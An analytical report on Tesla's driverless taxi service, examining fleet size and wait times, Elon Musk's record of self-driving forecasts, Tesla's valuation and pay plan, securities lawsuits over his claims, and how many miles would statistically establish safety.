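White complained that the cars tend to ignore speed limits. On test rides in 2025, he consistently saw them go 5 mph over the limit. Tesla told him it was safer to keep up with traffic, and White replied that the police would never advise a company to program its cars to speed. Tesla's answer implies that the speeding was deliberate, which seems to conflict with Musk's statement in April that the cars are programmed for maximum safety, unless keeping up with traffic is safer, as Tesla claims.

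### Why were there so few cars, and such long waits?

A small fleet leads to long waits because the nearest free car is usually far away. If *n* free cars are scattered at random over an area *A*, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is about ½√(*A*/*n*). Tesla's Austin zone covered 244 square miles in April. With 50 free cars, the nearest would be about 1.1 miles away on average, and with two, about 5.5 miles. If the route by road is 30% longer than the straight line and cars average 20 mph, the waits would be about 4 and 22 minutes.

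By this rough model, the waits of 15 to 25 minutes that Reuters often found correspond to between one and four free cars in the whole zone. Because of the square root, Tesla needs four times as many free cars to halve the wait. Enlarging the zone without adding cars makes the wait longer, and by mid-June Tesla had extended the zone around the entire Austin metro area.

Small fleets also run out of cars much more often. Suppose each car is busy 80% of the time, independently of the others. A fleet of three, the number of driverless cars the tracker showed as active in Houston in late May, would then have no free car about half the time. A fleet of 30 would have none free about 0.1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, for Austin's 50 cars to all be unavailable in 27% of checks, each would have to be busy about 97% of the time. Demand comes in peaks, so the real figure could be lower, but many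 of the 50 were probably off the road at any given moment.

Tesla had more cars than it was using. The tracker listed 56 inactive robotaxis in Austin in mid-May, and the Model Y is mass-produced, so the small fleet was largely a choice. Electrek argues that Tesla kept the fleet small, the zones tight and the routes slow for safety, because more cars drive more miles and have more crashes. Musk's statement in April that "rigorous validation" was the limiting factor supports this. Caution also makes commercial sense. Garrett Nelson, an analyst at CFRA, told Bloomberg that the potential liability and regulatory consequences of a mistake were "enormous". In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck and injured a pedestrian in California. Cruise lost its operating permit and eventually shut the service down.

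I'd expect caution to explain the number of driverless cars better than it explains the waits in Austin.

Tesla could have shortened those waits at little extra risk by adding cars with monitors, much as it had put more than 100 cars with drivers on the road in the Bay Area. It hasn't said why it didn't. Two plausible reasons are that Tesla would have had to pay the monitors, and that a bigger fleet with monitors would have done little to show that it could manage without them.

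Caution could also explain some of the other problems. The "restricted" area around Dallas City Hall was evidently off limits on purpose. Electrek says the car avoided the expressway because Tesla's system is more confident at low speeds. That is plausible, but Tesla hasn't confirmed it, and its first responder plan lists freeways among the roads the system can handle. The missed left turn looks more like a failure to work out the right move than like caution.

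Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies autonomous vehicles, sees the stuck and looping cars as likely signs that the technology isn't ready. He told Bloomberg that Tesla is "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". Outsiders can't easily tell whether Tesla is being more careful than it needs to be, in which case it could add hundreds of cars as soon as it decided to, or whether its software has to improve first. Musk's remark in April that very large-scale service should wait for version 15 somewhat supports Smith's reading.

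## How does the promise compare with Musk's earlier targets?

Musk's target for the end of 2026 was much smaller in Tel Aviv than it had been thirteen months earlier, when he predicted millions of autonomous Teslas. This time he gave no number. His record with dates gives little reason to trust even the smaller target. Of his 34 forecasts about self-driving whose outcome was clear by early December 2026, he had fully met three, and two of those were about when Tesla would start building a car.

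### From millions of cars to no number

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 April 2025, Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving autonomously in the second half of 2026. Axios' *Musk* contrasted this with the company's immediate plan, a pilot in Austin with 10 or 20 Model Ys. Tesla delivered 1.64 million vehicles in 2025, according to the financial research company Hudson Labs (2026), so a fleet of millions would have had to be mostly cars that customers already owned.

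Musk told CNBC on 20 May 2025 that Tesla would start with 10 cars in the first week, go to 20, 30 and 40, and reach 1,000 within a few months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Musk expresses confidence in robotaxi plans to CNBC*. He predicted "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" self-driving Teslas in the United States by the end of 2026, Carrier Management reports, and said people could sleep in them until they arrived. Asked whether every owner would get this through a software update, he said yes.

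The last step therefore depended on customers' cars, and Tesla has since postponed unsupervised driving in those cars to 2027. The target is out of reach without them. Tesla had about 30 driverless cars on the day of the Tel Aviv speech, and it would have had to double that number every 18 days to reach even 200,000 by 31 December.

In July 2025 Musk set his target in people rather than cars, forecasting that Tesla's ride service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. He promised to expand both cautiously and at a "hyper-exponential rate", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk scraps his 2025 sales growth target*, found the two hard to reconcile because Tesla had only about a dozen cars, which had covered 7,000 miles in a month. By October the year-end goal was 8 to 10 metropolitan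 areas, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla ended the year operating in two, Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee on every ride.

In January 2026, Musk made two forecasts for the end of the year. At Davos he said robotaxis would be "very, very widespread", without the "probably" he used in Tel Aviv, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. On the 28 January earnings call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), he said he expected fully autonomous vehicles in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States", and in dozens of major cities even if Tesla had to win approval place by place.

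| Statement | Due | Number of cars | Territory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, earnings call | second half of 2026 | "millions" | none named | mostly customers' cars |
| May 2025, CNBC | end of 2026 | hundreds of thousands, perhaps over a million | United States | robotaxis first, then customers' cars |
| July 2025, earnings call | end of 2025 | none | half the US population | ride-hailing |
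| October 2025, earnings call | end of 2025 | none | 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | ride-hailing |
| January 2026, Davos | end of 2026 | none | "very, very widespread" in the US | ride-hailing |
| January 2026, earnings call | end of 2026 | none | a quarter to half of the US, dozens of major cities | "fully autonomous vehicles" |
| April 2026, earnings call | end of 2026 | none | a dozen or so states | "unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" |
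| May 2026, Tel Aviv | end of 2026 | none | "widespread" in the US | cars with nobody inside |

The January fraction could refer to land area, population or states. If Musk meant states, a quarter is 12 or 13, so his "dozen or so" in April was at the bottom of the January range. Tesla's January plan for the first half of 2026 was easier to check. The company intended to open in seven more cities, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings*, and had opened in two by the day of the Tel Aviv speech.

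Musk had predicted a million cars, and he was right to lower his target when the evidence turned against it. But the new target has no number, which also makes it harder to fall short of.

### Older promises

In September 2013 Musk said that Tesla should be able to automate 90% of miles driven within three years. His 90% forecast in Tel Aviv was a much larger claim because it covered all driving, not only driving in Teslas.

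In October 2016 Musk set a goal of a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch", including charging, by the end of 2017. In April 2017 he expected it that November or December. In February 2018 he said it would happen within three months, or six at most, and in May 2019 he promised it by the end of that year, as Hudson Labs records. Tesla missed all of these dates. This is one of the more damaging failures on his record, because the drive needed only one car and a route that Tesla could choose and rehearse.

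Musk has also repeatedly described autonomous driving as solved. In June 2016 he said it was basically a solved problem, and at Davos in January 2026 he called it "essentially a solved problem".

In February 2019, Musk said he was "certain" that Tesla's self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, meaning that a car could pick its owner up in a parking lot and drive to the destination without intervention. CleanTechnica quotes him cautioning that people would wrongly take this to mean the system worked perfectly and "requires no observation". Hudson Labs counts the forecast as a failure because FSD still needs supervision, which is a stricter test than Musk had set. He also missed his own test, since Tesla didn't release even a limited beta of FSD until October 2020.

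### Counting hits and misses

A public list maintained by volunteers contains 37 dated forecasts that Musk made about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026. The table below scores them by these rules:

- Met: what he described happened by the last day of the period he named.
- Partly met: something of the kind arrived on time but lacked an important element. Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 as promised, for example, but with monitors.
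- Missed: everything else whose deadline has passed, including things that arrived late.
- Not yet due: the deadline is after 5 December 2026 and the forecast hasn't already come true.

The table also separates small starts from forecasts about large numbers or about software that works generally. A small start is a single demonstration, the start of production, or a first service in one or two places.

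| Result | Small starts | Scale or general ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Partly met | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Missed | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Not yet due | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 28 | 37 |

Musk fully met three (9%) of the 34 forecasts that have an outcome. In one, from June 2025, he gave the dates of the Austin launch and of the first trip by a Tesla from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside. In the other two, he predicted when Tesla would start making the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla started production very slowly in April 2026.

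The choice of entries probably makes Musk's record look somewhat worse than it is. People who compile such lists tend to remember grand promises that failed and leave out modest ones that came true. On 12 October 2020, for example, Musk said that Tesla would release a limited FSD beta on 20 October, and it did. But the list also leaves out some missed targets, such as 1,000 cars within months and 8 to 10 metropolitan areas.

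Double counting is a bigger problem. Three of the 28 missed targets were for the same coast-to-coast drive, and nearly all 28 were missed because the software still needed someone watching, so together they are much weaker evidence than 28 independent misses would be.

Self-driving is also one of his weaker subjects in other counts, which use different rules. Hudson Labs lists 11 forecasts that Musk made about autonomy or robotaxis from 2019 through 2021, of which only the FSD beta arrived on time. Of the 32 other forecasts from those years that Hudson Labs could judge, on subjects such as factories, deliveries and batteries, seven (22%) came true on time. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. found that 7 of 43 predictions on all subjects (16%) came true on time, as did 2 of the 17 about Tesla or cars (12%). They excluded predictions that Musk could easily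 make come true himself, which lowers the score.

In the largest count, The New York Times found that Musk had set 602 business goals with deadlines over 15 years, NDTV reports. More than 60 were about autonomy and robotaxis, according to The Daily Beast. Musk achieved about 19% of the 602 on time, while 35% were late or never happened. The rest were impossible to verify or not yet due. Excluding those, he met about 35% of his goals on time. The Times also found that his success rate had fallen over the years. FlowingData (2026) notes that the number of goals he achieved each year has changed little in the past five years, so the rate seems to have fallen because he is making more promises.

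### Do small launches do better than large numbers?

Musk met three of his nine forecasts about small-scale starts and none of the 25 others whose outcomes are known. That is a real difference, though nine is a small sample and deciding which forecasts belong in each group takes some judgment.

The size of a target seems to matter, not just its deadline. Small targets tend to be due sooner, which makes them easier to predict, but Musk also missed large targets that were only months away. In July 2020, July 2023 and July 2025, he predicted major advances by the end of the same year, and none of them arrived.

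Tesla's delay in removing its Austin safety monitors shows how Musk's smaller targets slip. In January 2025 Musk announced that Tesla would launch unsupervised FSD in Austin by June, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla North's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Will Launch With No Safety Driver* (2025) reported that he was still promising fully driverless cars a month before the launch. Tesla opened the service on time but put an employee in every car as a monitor. In July it told shareholders only that the monitors would "eventually" go. They were still needed, since one had recently had to stop a car from driving over a railroad crossing as a train approached, Hetzner wrote.

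In September 2025 Musk said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year. In October he narrowed this to "at least large parts of Austin", according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Tesla gave its first paid rides without a monitor in January 2026, at first with another car following behind. On 28 January Musk said Tesla had stopped using the chase cars about a day earlier. Driverless cars began serving the whole Austin zone only in early June. Tesla was seven months late by the original forecast, and between a few weeks and five months late by the October one, depending on what counts as "large parts".

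Musk also missed the target he set at Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, when he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He was counting cars that customers would own. Tesla would soon have 500,000 cars on the road with the necessary cameras, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*, and he expected software to turn them into taxis from the second quarter of 2020. Owners would rent out their idle cars, and Tesla would keep 20% to 25% of each fare. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the plan "a pipe dream".

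Under this plan, either all suitable cars become robotaxis or none do, depending on whether the software can drive alone, so a forecast based on it is very unlikely to be half right. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no robotaxis. The number of suitable cars was also wrong, because Tesla's 2019 computer turned out to be inadequate for unsupervised driving.

Musk reasoned the same way when he returned to the one-million figure in 2025, and again on the January 2026 call, when he said investors underrated the plan to let owners add their cars to the fleet, because "we've got millions of cars with AI4 that can do this". (AI4 is Tesla's fourth-generation computer.) Tesla's own fleet has to grow car by car, and it has grown slowly. By early May 2026, more than ten months after the launch, it had about 50 cars in Austin, where Musk had expected 1,000 within a few months.

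### Regulators, optimism and late arrivals

Musk often made his forecasts conditional on regulators. In 2019 he expected approval "at least in some jurisdictions" by the end of 2020, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). The July 2025 forecast was "subject to regulatory approvals". In Forrester's *Tesla's Q2 2025 Earnings*, the analyst Paul Miller called that condition important because approvals take time. In January 2026 Musk said a big factor would be federal preemption, a national law that overrides state rules.

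These conditions deserve some weight, because if a car is ready but a state won't allow it, the forecaster was still right about the car. California is a plausible example, since Tesla said it was using drivers there while it waited for approval.

Regulation can explain part of the shortfall in territory, but not most of the record. Texas is a better test of this explanation, because companies there needed no state authorization until 28 May 2026, yet Tesla kept its safety monitors through the end of 2025. In Arizona, Tesla had a permit but had started no driverless service by the time Musk spoke in Tel Aviv. The coast-to-coast drive would have needed no special approval with a person behind the wheel. Musk's separate claim in July 2025 that Tesla would "technically be able" to serve half the population by the end of the year was about the technology.

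Musk has also admitted to optimism many times. In July 2023 he said "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time", and in October 2024 he said he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Shareholders were already asking how reliable his forecasts were in June 2018 (Wieczner, 2018, *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays*). At Davos he defended his optimism, saying that for quality of life it is better to "err on the side of being an optimist and wrong".

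That may be good advice for living, and ambitious dates may motivate engineers, but dates set for those reasons are goals, and listeners shouldn't treat them as forecasts. Musk has said his dates are forecasts. In a 2024 post that Greenberg and M. cite, he wrote that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so half his predictions should be late and half early. If that were true and the predictions were independent, he would have about a 1 in 850 chance of getting two or fewer out of 17 right. They aren't independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but 2 of 17 is still hard to reconcile with his claim. Someone who knows his dates are too early can also set later ones, and Musk mostly hasn't.

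Musk's best defence is that much of what he promised did happen. "It doesn't mean we're always on time, but we get it done", he told investors in July 2025. Hudson Labs' list has many examples. Tesla opened its factory near Berlin less than three months late and delivered the first Cybertrucks about two years late. The Model Y became the world's best-selling car in 2023, a year later than he had forecast, but its production started months early.

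The delays in self-driving are longer. In April 2020 Musk said Tesla could have robotaxis in some markets in 2021, but the first paid rides without a monitor came four years after that deadline. In April 2019 he said Tesla would be making cars without steering wheels or pedals within three years, and it took seven. But Tesla did eventually do both, and many people had doubted that it would.

A slow start also doesn't prove a product will stay small. Model 3 production was 84% below Musk's forecast in its first quarter, as Wieczner notes, yet by 2021 Tesla was delivering more than 900,000 cars a year. Musk made this argument about robotaxis on CNBC, saying that "these things happen slowly but then all at once" (quoted in Musk Wiki's *CNBC / David Faber (2025)*). Driverless cars could spread this way, because software that works in one car can work in a million similar ones. But Musk could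 have made the same argument in any year since 2016, whatever the state of the software.

### What the record implies for the Tel Aviv forecast

Musk had set a deadline for full or better-than-human self-driving in every year from 2017 through 2023. A forecast is informative only if the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is about to come true, so hearing Musk say "this year" in any of those years told a listener almost nothing about when self-driving would arrive. A listener in May 2026 should therefore have started with how often such forecasts come true, then adjusted for what was different this time.

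Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple starting estimate. If *s* of *n* earlier forecasts came true, it puts the chance for the next one at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a short run of failures from implying that success is impossible. Three of the nine forecasts of small starts came true, so the rule gives 36% for the next one. None of the 25 forecasts of scale or general ability did, which gives 4%. Those 25 overlap so much that they may count as only about five independent forecasts, which would raise the estimate to 14%.

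If "widespread" requires only one driverless car outside Texas, Musk's record suggests about a one-in-three chance that the promise will come true. If he meant that large numbers of Americans would be able to get a ride, roughly 4% to 14% is a better starting point. Both figures are well below the better-than-even odds that "probably" implies.

The main difference in May 2026 was that Tesla already had cars carrying passengers with no employee on board, which it did not have when Musk made his forecasts before 2026. Suppose such a service is four times as likely to exist seven months before a successful expansion as before a failed one. A starting estimate of a 10% chance of success (odds of 1 to 9) then rises to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9). The factor of four is a guess, but it would have to be more than nine to bring the estimate above 50%.

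This reasoning could still be wrong. Musk's misses share a cause, so they would no longer be a good guide once Tesla removed it. The first driverless rides in Austin were a sign that Tesla had begun to do so. His targets have also become easier, and failing to put a million cars on the road is fairly weak evidence of whether Tesla can open in a dozen states. Greenberg and M. add that someone with real skill can still score low if the targets are hard enough, although that doesn't excuse sounding confident about them. Anyone who had concluded by mid-2025 that Tesla would never carry passengers without an employee in the car would have been wrong within a year.

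## What do investors and courts make of Musk's dates?

Musk's record gives investors good reason to discount his dates, but they can't ignore them, because Tesla's current profits are far too small to explain its share price. Courts have so far let him keep making such forecasts. US law protects a prediction that the speaker honestly believes, even if it proves badly wrong, but gives much less protection to false statements about the present.

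### Why a date is worth billions of dollars

Tesla's price-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share, was 416 in mid-May 2026, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made bold new bet that could lift TSLA stock* (2026). The shares closed at $409.99 on 18 May, so a buyer paid that much for roughly $1 of annual profit.

At 20 times earnings, a fairly ordinary price for an established company, Tesla's shares would cost about $20, so some 95% of the actual price rested on hopes that profits would grow. A price this high relative to earnings can also mean that profits are temporarily low, and Tesla's car deliveries had fallen two years in a row. But even if profits quadrupled, the shares would cost only about $80 at 20 times earnings.

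The ratio doesn't show how much of that hope was for driverless cars and how much was for Tesla's other projects, such as its humanoid robots. Deutsche Bank analysts quoted in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026) expected investors to look past weak car sales to both. Musk has repeatedly argued that Tesla's share price depends on self-driving, according to Fortune (2023).

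Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) lists 3.76 billion shares outstanding in April. At the 18 May closing price, they were worth $1.54 trillion. The count probably includes 424 million shares that Tesla issued to Musk under his pay plan but that he hasn't earned. Without them, the company was worth about $1.37 trillion.

Dates matter because a profit that comes later is worth less today. If $1 trillion of Tesla's value came from expected profits on driverless cars, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, a one-year delay in all those profits would reduce their value to $1 trillion divided by 1.10, or $909 billion. Shareholders would lose about $90 billion even if the cars did just as well in the end. The loss would be larger if investors took the delay as a sign that the software might never be good enough, or that Waymo would get the customers first.

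By this arithmetic, a one-year slip alone would take about 7% off Tesla's value, which is painful but less than the shares had gained in the previous month. The Miami Herald article therefore goes too far when it argues that Tesla's valuation "requires Musk's timelines to hold, not just trend in the right direction". Investors who have followed Musk for years have presumably allowed for some lateness already.

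### The fall on 18 May

Tesla's shares fell 2.9% on the day of the Tel Aviv speech, cutting the company's value by about $41 billion. The Miami Herald calls the drop "a tell" and suggests that investors were unwilling to pay for the same promise twice.

That may be right, but the fall is very weak evidence for it. Musk spoke hours before the US market opened, so traders had all day to react, but he had already made a stronger version of the forecast at Davos in January. If the price already reflected what investors thought of it, repeating it should have barely moved the shares.

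The shares were also falling before he spoke. They had traded near $445 in mid-May, after rising about 26% in a month, and must have closed at about $422 on the last trading day before the speech, so about two thirds of the drop from $445 to $410 came before it. Tesla's shares are also volatile. If they typically move up or down by 3% a day, the speech would have needed an effect of about 6% to stand out from ordinary daily movements. To measure a smaller effect, an analyst would have to subtract the day's movement in the market and in similar stocks, then look at trading right after the remarks.

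### Wedbush and the doubters

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, had one of the most optimistic views. He set a price target of $600, 46% above the 18 May close, which would value Tesla at $2 trillion excluding Musk's unearned shares. In his optimistic case, Tesla would be worth $3 trillion by the end of 2026, or about $900 a share. Ives argued that Tesla's robotaxi plans were about to move "from vision to execution".

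This view has some merit, since Tesla had by then taken the employee out of a few cars. But Ives's $3 trillion case had the same deadline as Musk's promise. It required investors to be convinced within seven months that a fleet of about 30 cars would become an enormous business.

Morgan Stanley cut its rating to "equal weight", which means it expected Tesla to do about as well as the other stocks its analysts cover. It cited a stretched valuation and uncertain car sales in 2026, and kept its price target at $425, only 4% above the 18 May close. The average target among analysts was $412.25, almost exactly the market price.

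These cautious analysts argued that buyers were already paying for a large success, not that the taxis would fail. At $425 a share Tesla would be worth about $1.4 trillion, which would be hard to justify for a carmaker with annual profits of $3 billion to $4 billion and no prospect of improvement. On their view, shareholders could earn a mediocre return even if Musk kept his promise.

### A million robotaxis by 2035

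Tesla's board included a robotaxi target in Musk's new pay plan, which shareholders approved on 6 November 2025 with about 77% of votes in favor, excluding abstentions, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The plan offers Musk up to 423.7 million shares in 12 equal blocks. To earn each block, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a new threshold, from $2 trillion for the first block to $8.5 trillion for the last, and reach one more of 12 operating milestones. Eight milestones are profit targets and four are product targets, including "1 Million Robotaxis in Commercial Operation".

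The agreement defines the terms much more carefully than Musk does on stage:

- A robotaxi is a vehicle that uses FSD and offers transportation "without a human driver in the vehicle".
- Tesla, or somebody acting on its behalf, must operate the cars commercially as part of a transportation service. Customers' cars that join Tesla's fleet would probably count.
- The number is a daily average over three consecutive months, so a million cars on one good day wouldn't be enough.
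- Musk has ten years from the grant date, until September 2035.

The Bay Area cars clearly fail this test while they have a driver at the wheel. A car with a safety monitor in the passenger seat is a harder case, because the monitor can stop the car but arguably isn't its driver. The board, or one of its committees, makes the final decision. The agreement sets no minimum number of rides or miles per car and doesn't require the cars to be in the United States.

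This schedule is far slower than the one Musk gave CNBC less than four months before the board granted the award, when he said there might be over a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2026. The two aren't strictly comparable, because his number included private cars and the award sets a time limit, not a forecast. Tesla had about 30 driverless cars in May 2026. To reach a million by 2035, it would have to double that number 15 times, or about once every seven months, which is fast but conceivable.

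The robotaxi milestone in Musk's pay plan gives him less reason to hurry, or to exaggerate, than its prominence suggests. The first block of shares requires any one of the 12 milestones, the second any two, and so on, so he strictly needs the robotaxis only for the twelfth. In practice he would need some very large new business well before that, because the highest profit milestones are $400 billion a year. Still, the first block alone would gain him roughly $7 billion to $9 billion at a market value of $2 trillion, after the plan deducts $334.09 a share.

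Musk earns nothing under the plan from a forecast that lifts the shares for only a week. Tesla's average market value must be above the step over both six months and the latest 30 days. He must also remain in a senior executive role, and ordinarily no shares vest before March 2033. A million robotaxis would satisfy the milestone in 2034 as well as in 2027, so he gets no bonus for keeping the Tel Aviv date. But the plan rewards him for keeping investors hopeful over long periods, since every block of shares depends on the share price.

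One clause strengthens that incentive. If something outside Tesla's control, such as a law that restricts robotaxis, seriously hurts its chances of reaching one of the newer product goals, Musk can earn blocks without the required number of operating milestones. From September 2028, he would only need Tesla's market value to stay high enough for a year. Tesla's board told shareholders that Musk is "rewarded only if and when he delivers extraordinary performance", but under this clause the performance could consist entirely of a high share price. A regulator who kept Tesla's taxis off the road would make it easier for him to earn blocks, provided investors stayed enthusiastic.

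### What investors must prove

Shareholders who lose money can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. They must show, among other things, that a statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it, and that he intended to deceive or was extremely reckless (scienter). The fact that a forecast turned out wrong does not prove either point.

The main test of Musk's self-driving dates is *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a proposed class action that investors filed in California in February 2023. They accused Tesla, Musk and two current and former finance chiefs of "artificially inflat[ing]" the stock, Fortune reported. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements fell under a legal safe harbor for forecasts, were too general to sue over, or were not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk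 Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

Lawyers call "too general" statements puffery. If an executive says that his company's technology is amazing, no reasonable investor is supposed to rely on the statement, because nobody could check it. A claim that the company has 500 cars in service isn't puffery. Many of Musk's remarks fall in between, because they give a specific date for a vaguely described achievement.

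Congress created the safe harbor in 1995, in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. It protects a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. If the forecast is spoken, someone must tell listeners that results could differ materially and where to find the written warnings. Even without adequate warnings, the safe harbor still protects the forecast unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

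Companies with certain recent violations cannot claim this protection. The investors argued that Tesla had lost it because of an earlier settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Martínez-Olguín disagreed, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

In 2017 Musk and Tesla made optimistic statements about building 5,000 cars a week, and factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable. Investors sued, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their suit in January 2021. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains that such targets qualify for the safe harbor if they come with meaningful warnings, and that disagreement inside a company does not by itself establish scienter, the state of mind required for fraud.

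### The appeal over the self-driving dates

The *Lamontagne* investors appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 2 December 2025. Its decision in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) covers statements about safety, what the software could do, and when it would be finished.

The investors challenged eight statements about timing, and the judges held that at least four were clearly opinions. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Omnicare*, an opinion can be fraudulent if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads because he left out facts about its basis. The judges found that the investors hadn't adequately alleged any of these.

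The investors' one promising piece of evidence was a set of letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles from late 2020 and March 2021, in which Tesla described its software much more soberly than Musk had. The judges said the letters couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. In any case, Tesla hadn't told the regulators that his schedule was impossible, only that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

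The investors also pointed to Musk's large share sales as a motive. The court noted that he sold after the bad news was out and may have needed the money to buy Twitter. It gave more weight to Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned. Tesla won partly because it had told investors in writing not to count on the kind of schedule Musk was giving them in his spoken remarks.

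Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported on 9 January that the court had refused a rehearing. The judges held that the complaint didn't contain enough to let a fraud case go ahead, but they never decided whether Musk's dates were reasonable. Avoiding a fraud case is a very low standard for a forecast to meet.

### The robotaxi suit in Texas

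Another investor, Denise Morand, sued in federal court in Texas in August 2025, six weeks after the Austin launch. Her complaint covers people who bought shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, according to CFO Dive. She accuses Tesla, Musk and the company's current and former finance chiefs of concealing a "significant risk" that the self-driving cars, including the Robotaxi, were dangerous. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* (2025) connects the suit to driving errors on the first rides in Austin.

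Tesla has asked Judge Robert Pitman to dismiss the case, arguing that it already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California, Ruscoe (2026) reported on 22 April in *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*. Law360's case page, *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*, lists no later development. Pitman doesn't have to follow the California result, because Texas is in a different appeals circuit and the Ninth Circuit marked its decision as non-precedential even for its own courts. Morand can also cite how taxis behaved on real streets, which the earlier investors couldn't. But the period her suit covers ends on the day of the launch, so it doesn't include anything Musk said in Tel Aviv.

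### Forecasts and facts

Musk has done worse in court over statements about the present. A jury found that he had defrauded Twitter investors by casting doubt on his existing agreement to buy the company. The judge found it "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. In July 2026 the judge trimmed the verdict but denied Musk a new trial.

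A case about General Motors' former robotaxi company, Cruise, is closer to Tesla's situation. In February 2026 Judge Shalina Kumar held that investors had adequately alleged misstatements about Cruise's ability to run a fully driverless business without more research and development. She still released GM and its executives because Cruise's former chief had made those statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Investors can test a claim that a company is ready now against its own records, unlike a forecast that it will be ready next year.

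Tesla made a claim of that kind to its customers when it stated on its website that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Owners sued, and in April 2026 Musk conceded that millions of older cars lacked that hardware. On 16 October the Ninth Circuit ruled that the owners couldn't sue as a class because nothing proved that all of them had seen the statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling wasn't based on whether the statement was true, and owners can still sue individually. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Tesla's shares fell anyway.

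Musk's sentence in Tel Aviv combined a fact with a forecast. He said some Teslas already ran with nobody inside, which was true. If it had been false, the safe harbor wouldn't have helped him, because the claim was about the present. A true statement can still mislead by omitting something important, and an investor might complain that Musk didn't mention how few cars there were or how long people waited for them. That complaint would be weak, because "some" doesn't suggest a large number and Reuters had published its findings on the waits six days earlier.

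Musk said the service would "probably be widespread" by the end of the year, but he put no number on "widespread," which makes the forecast hard to judge and would make it very hard to sue over. If nobody in Tel Aviv gave the spoken warnings that the law requires, Tesla couldn't rely on the part of the safe harbor that depends on them, but investors would still have to prove that Musk knew the forecast was false. Their best evidence would be his April remark that very large-scale service should wait for version 15 of the software. Musk could answer that he had meant a small service in many states.

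## What limits how fast driverless Teslas can spread?

By the autumn of 2026, Tesla had permission to run driverless taxis in more places than it served. Permission was a smaller limit than proving the software safe, which takes an enormous number of miles, and running the fleet day to day, which takes staff and money. Federal permission mattered mainly for the Cybercab, because NHTSA was still examining whether a car without a steering wheel or pedals was legal.

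### How many miles would prove it?

A fleet that has driven *n* miles without killing anyone may be safe or just lucky. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if no deaths occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n* per mile, a result statisticians call the "rule of three".

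About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars are no worse, Tesla would need at least 250 million miles without a death, the distance *n* at which 3/*n* falls to 1.2 per 100 million. By 21 October 2026 its cars had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles, just over 1% of that. Even with no deaths, that distance can only rule out a rate above 91 per 100 million, which is 76 times the human rate. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.04 deaths over the same distance, so an absence of deaths would be almost no evidence yet that Tesla's cars are as safe.

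A car at least as safe as a human driver could also fail this test. One exactly as safe would have only a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A car ten times as safe, which is what Musk expects, would have about a 75% chance. After a single death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. Showing that the cars are ten times as safe would take 2.5 billion miles without a death.

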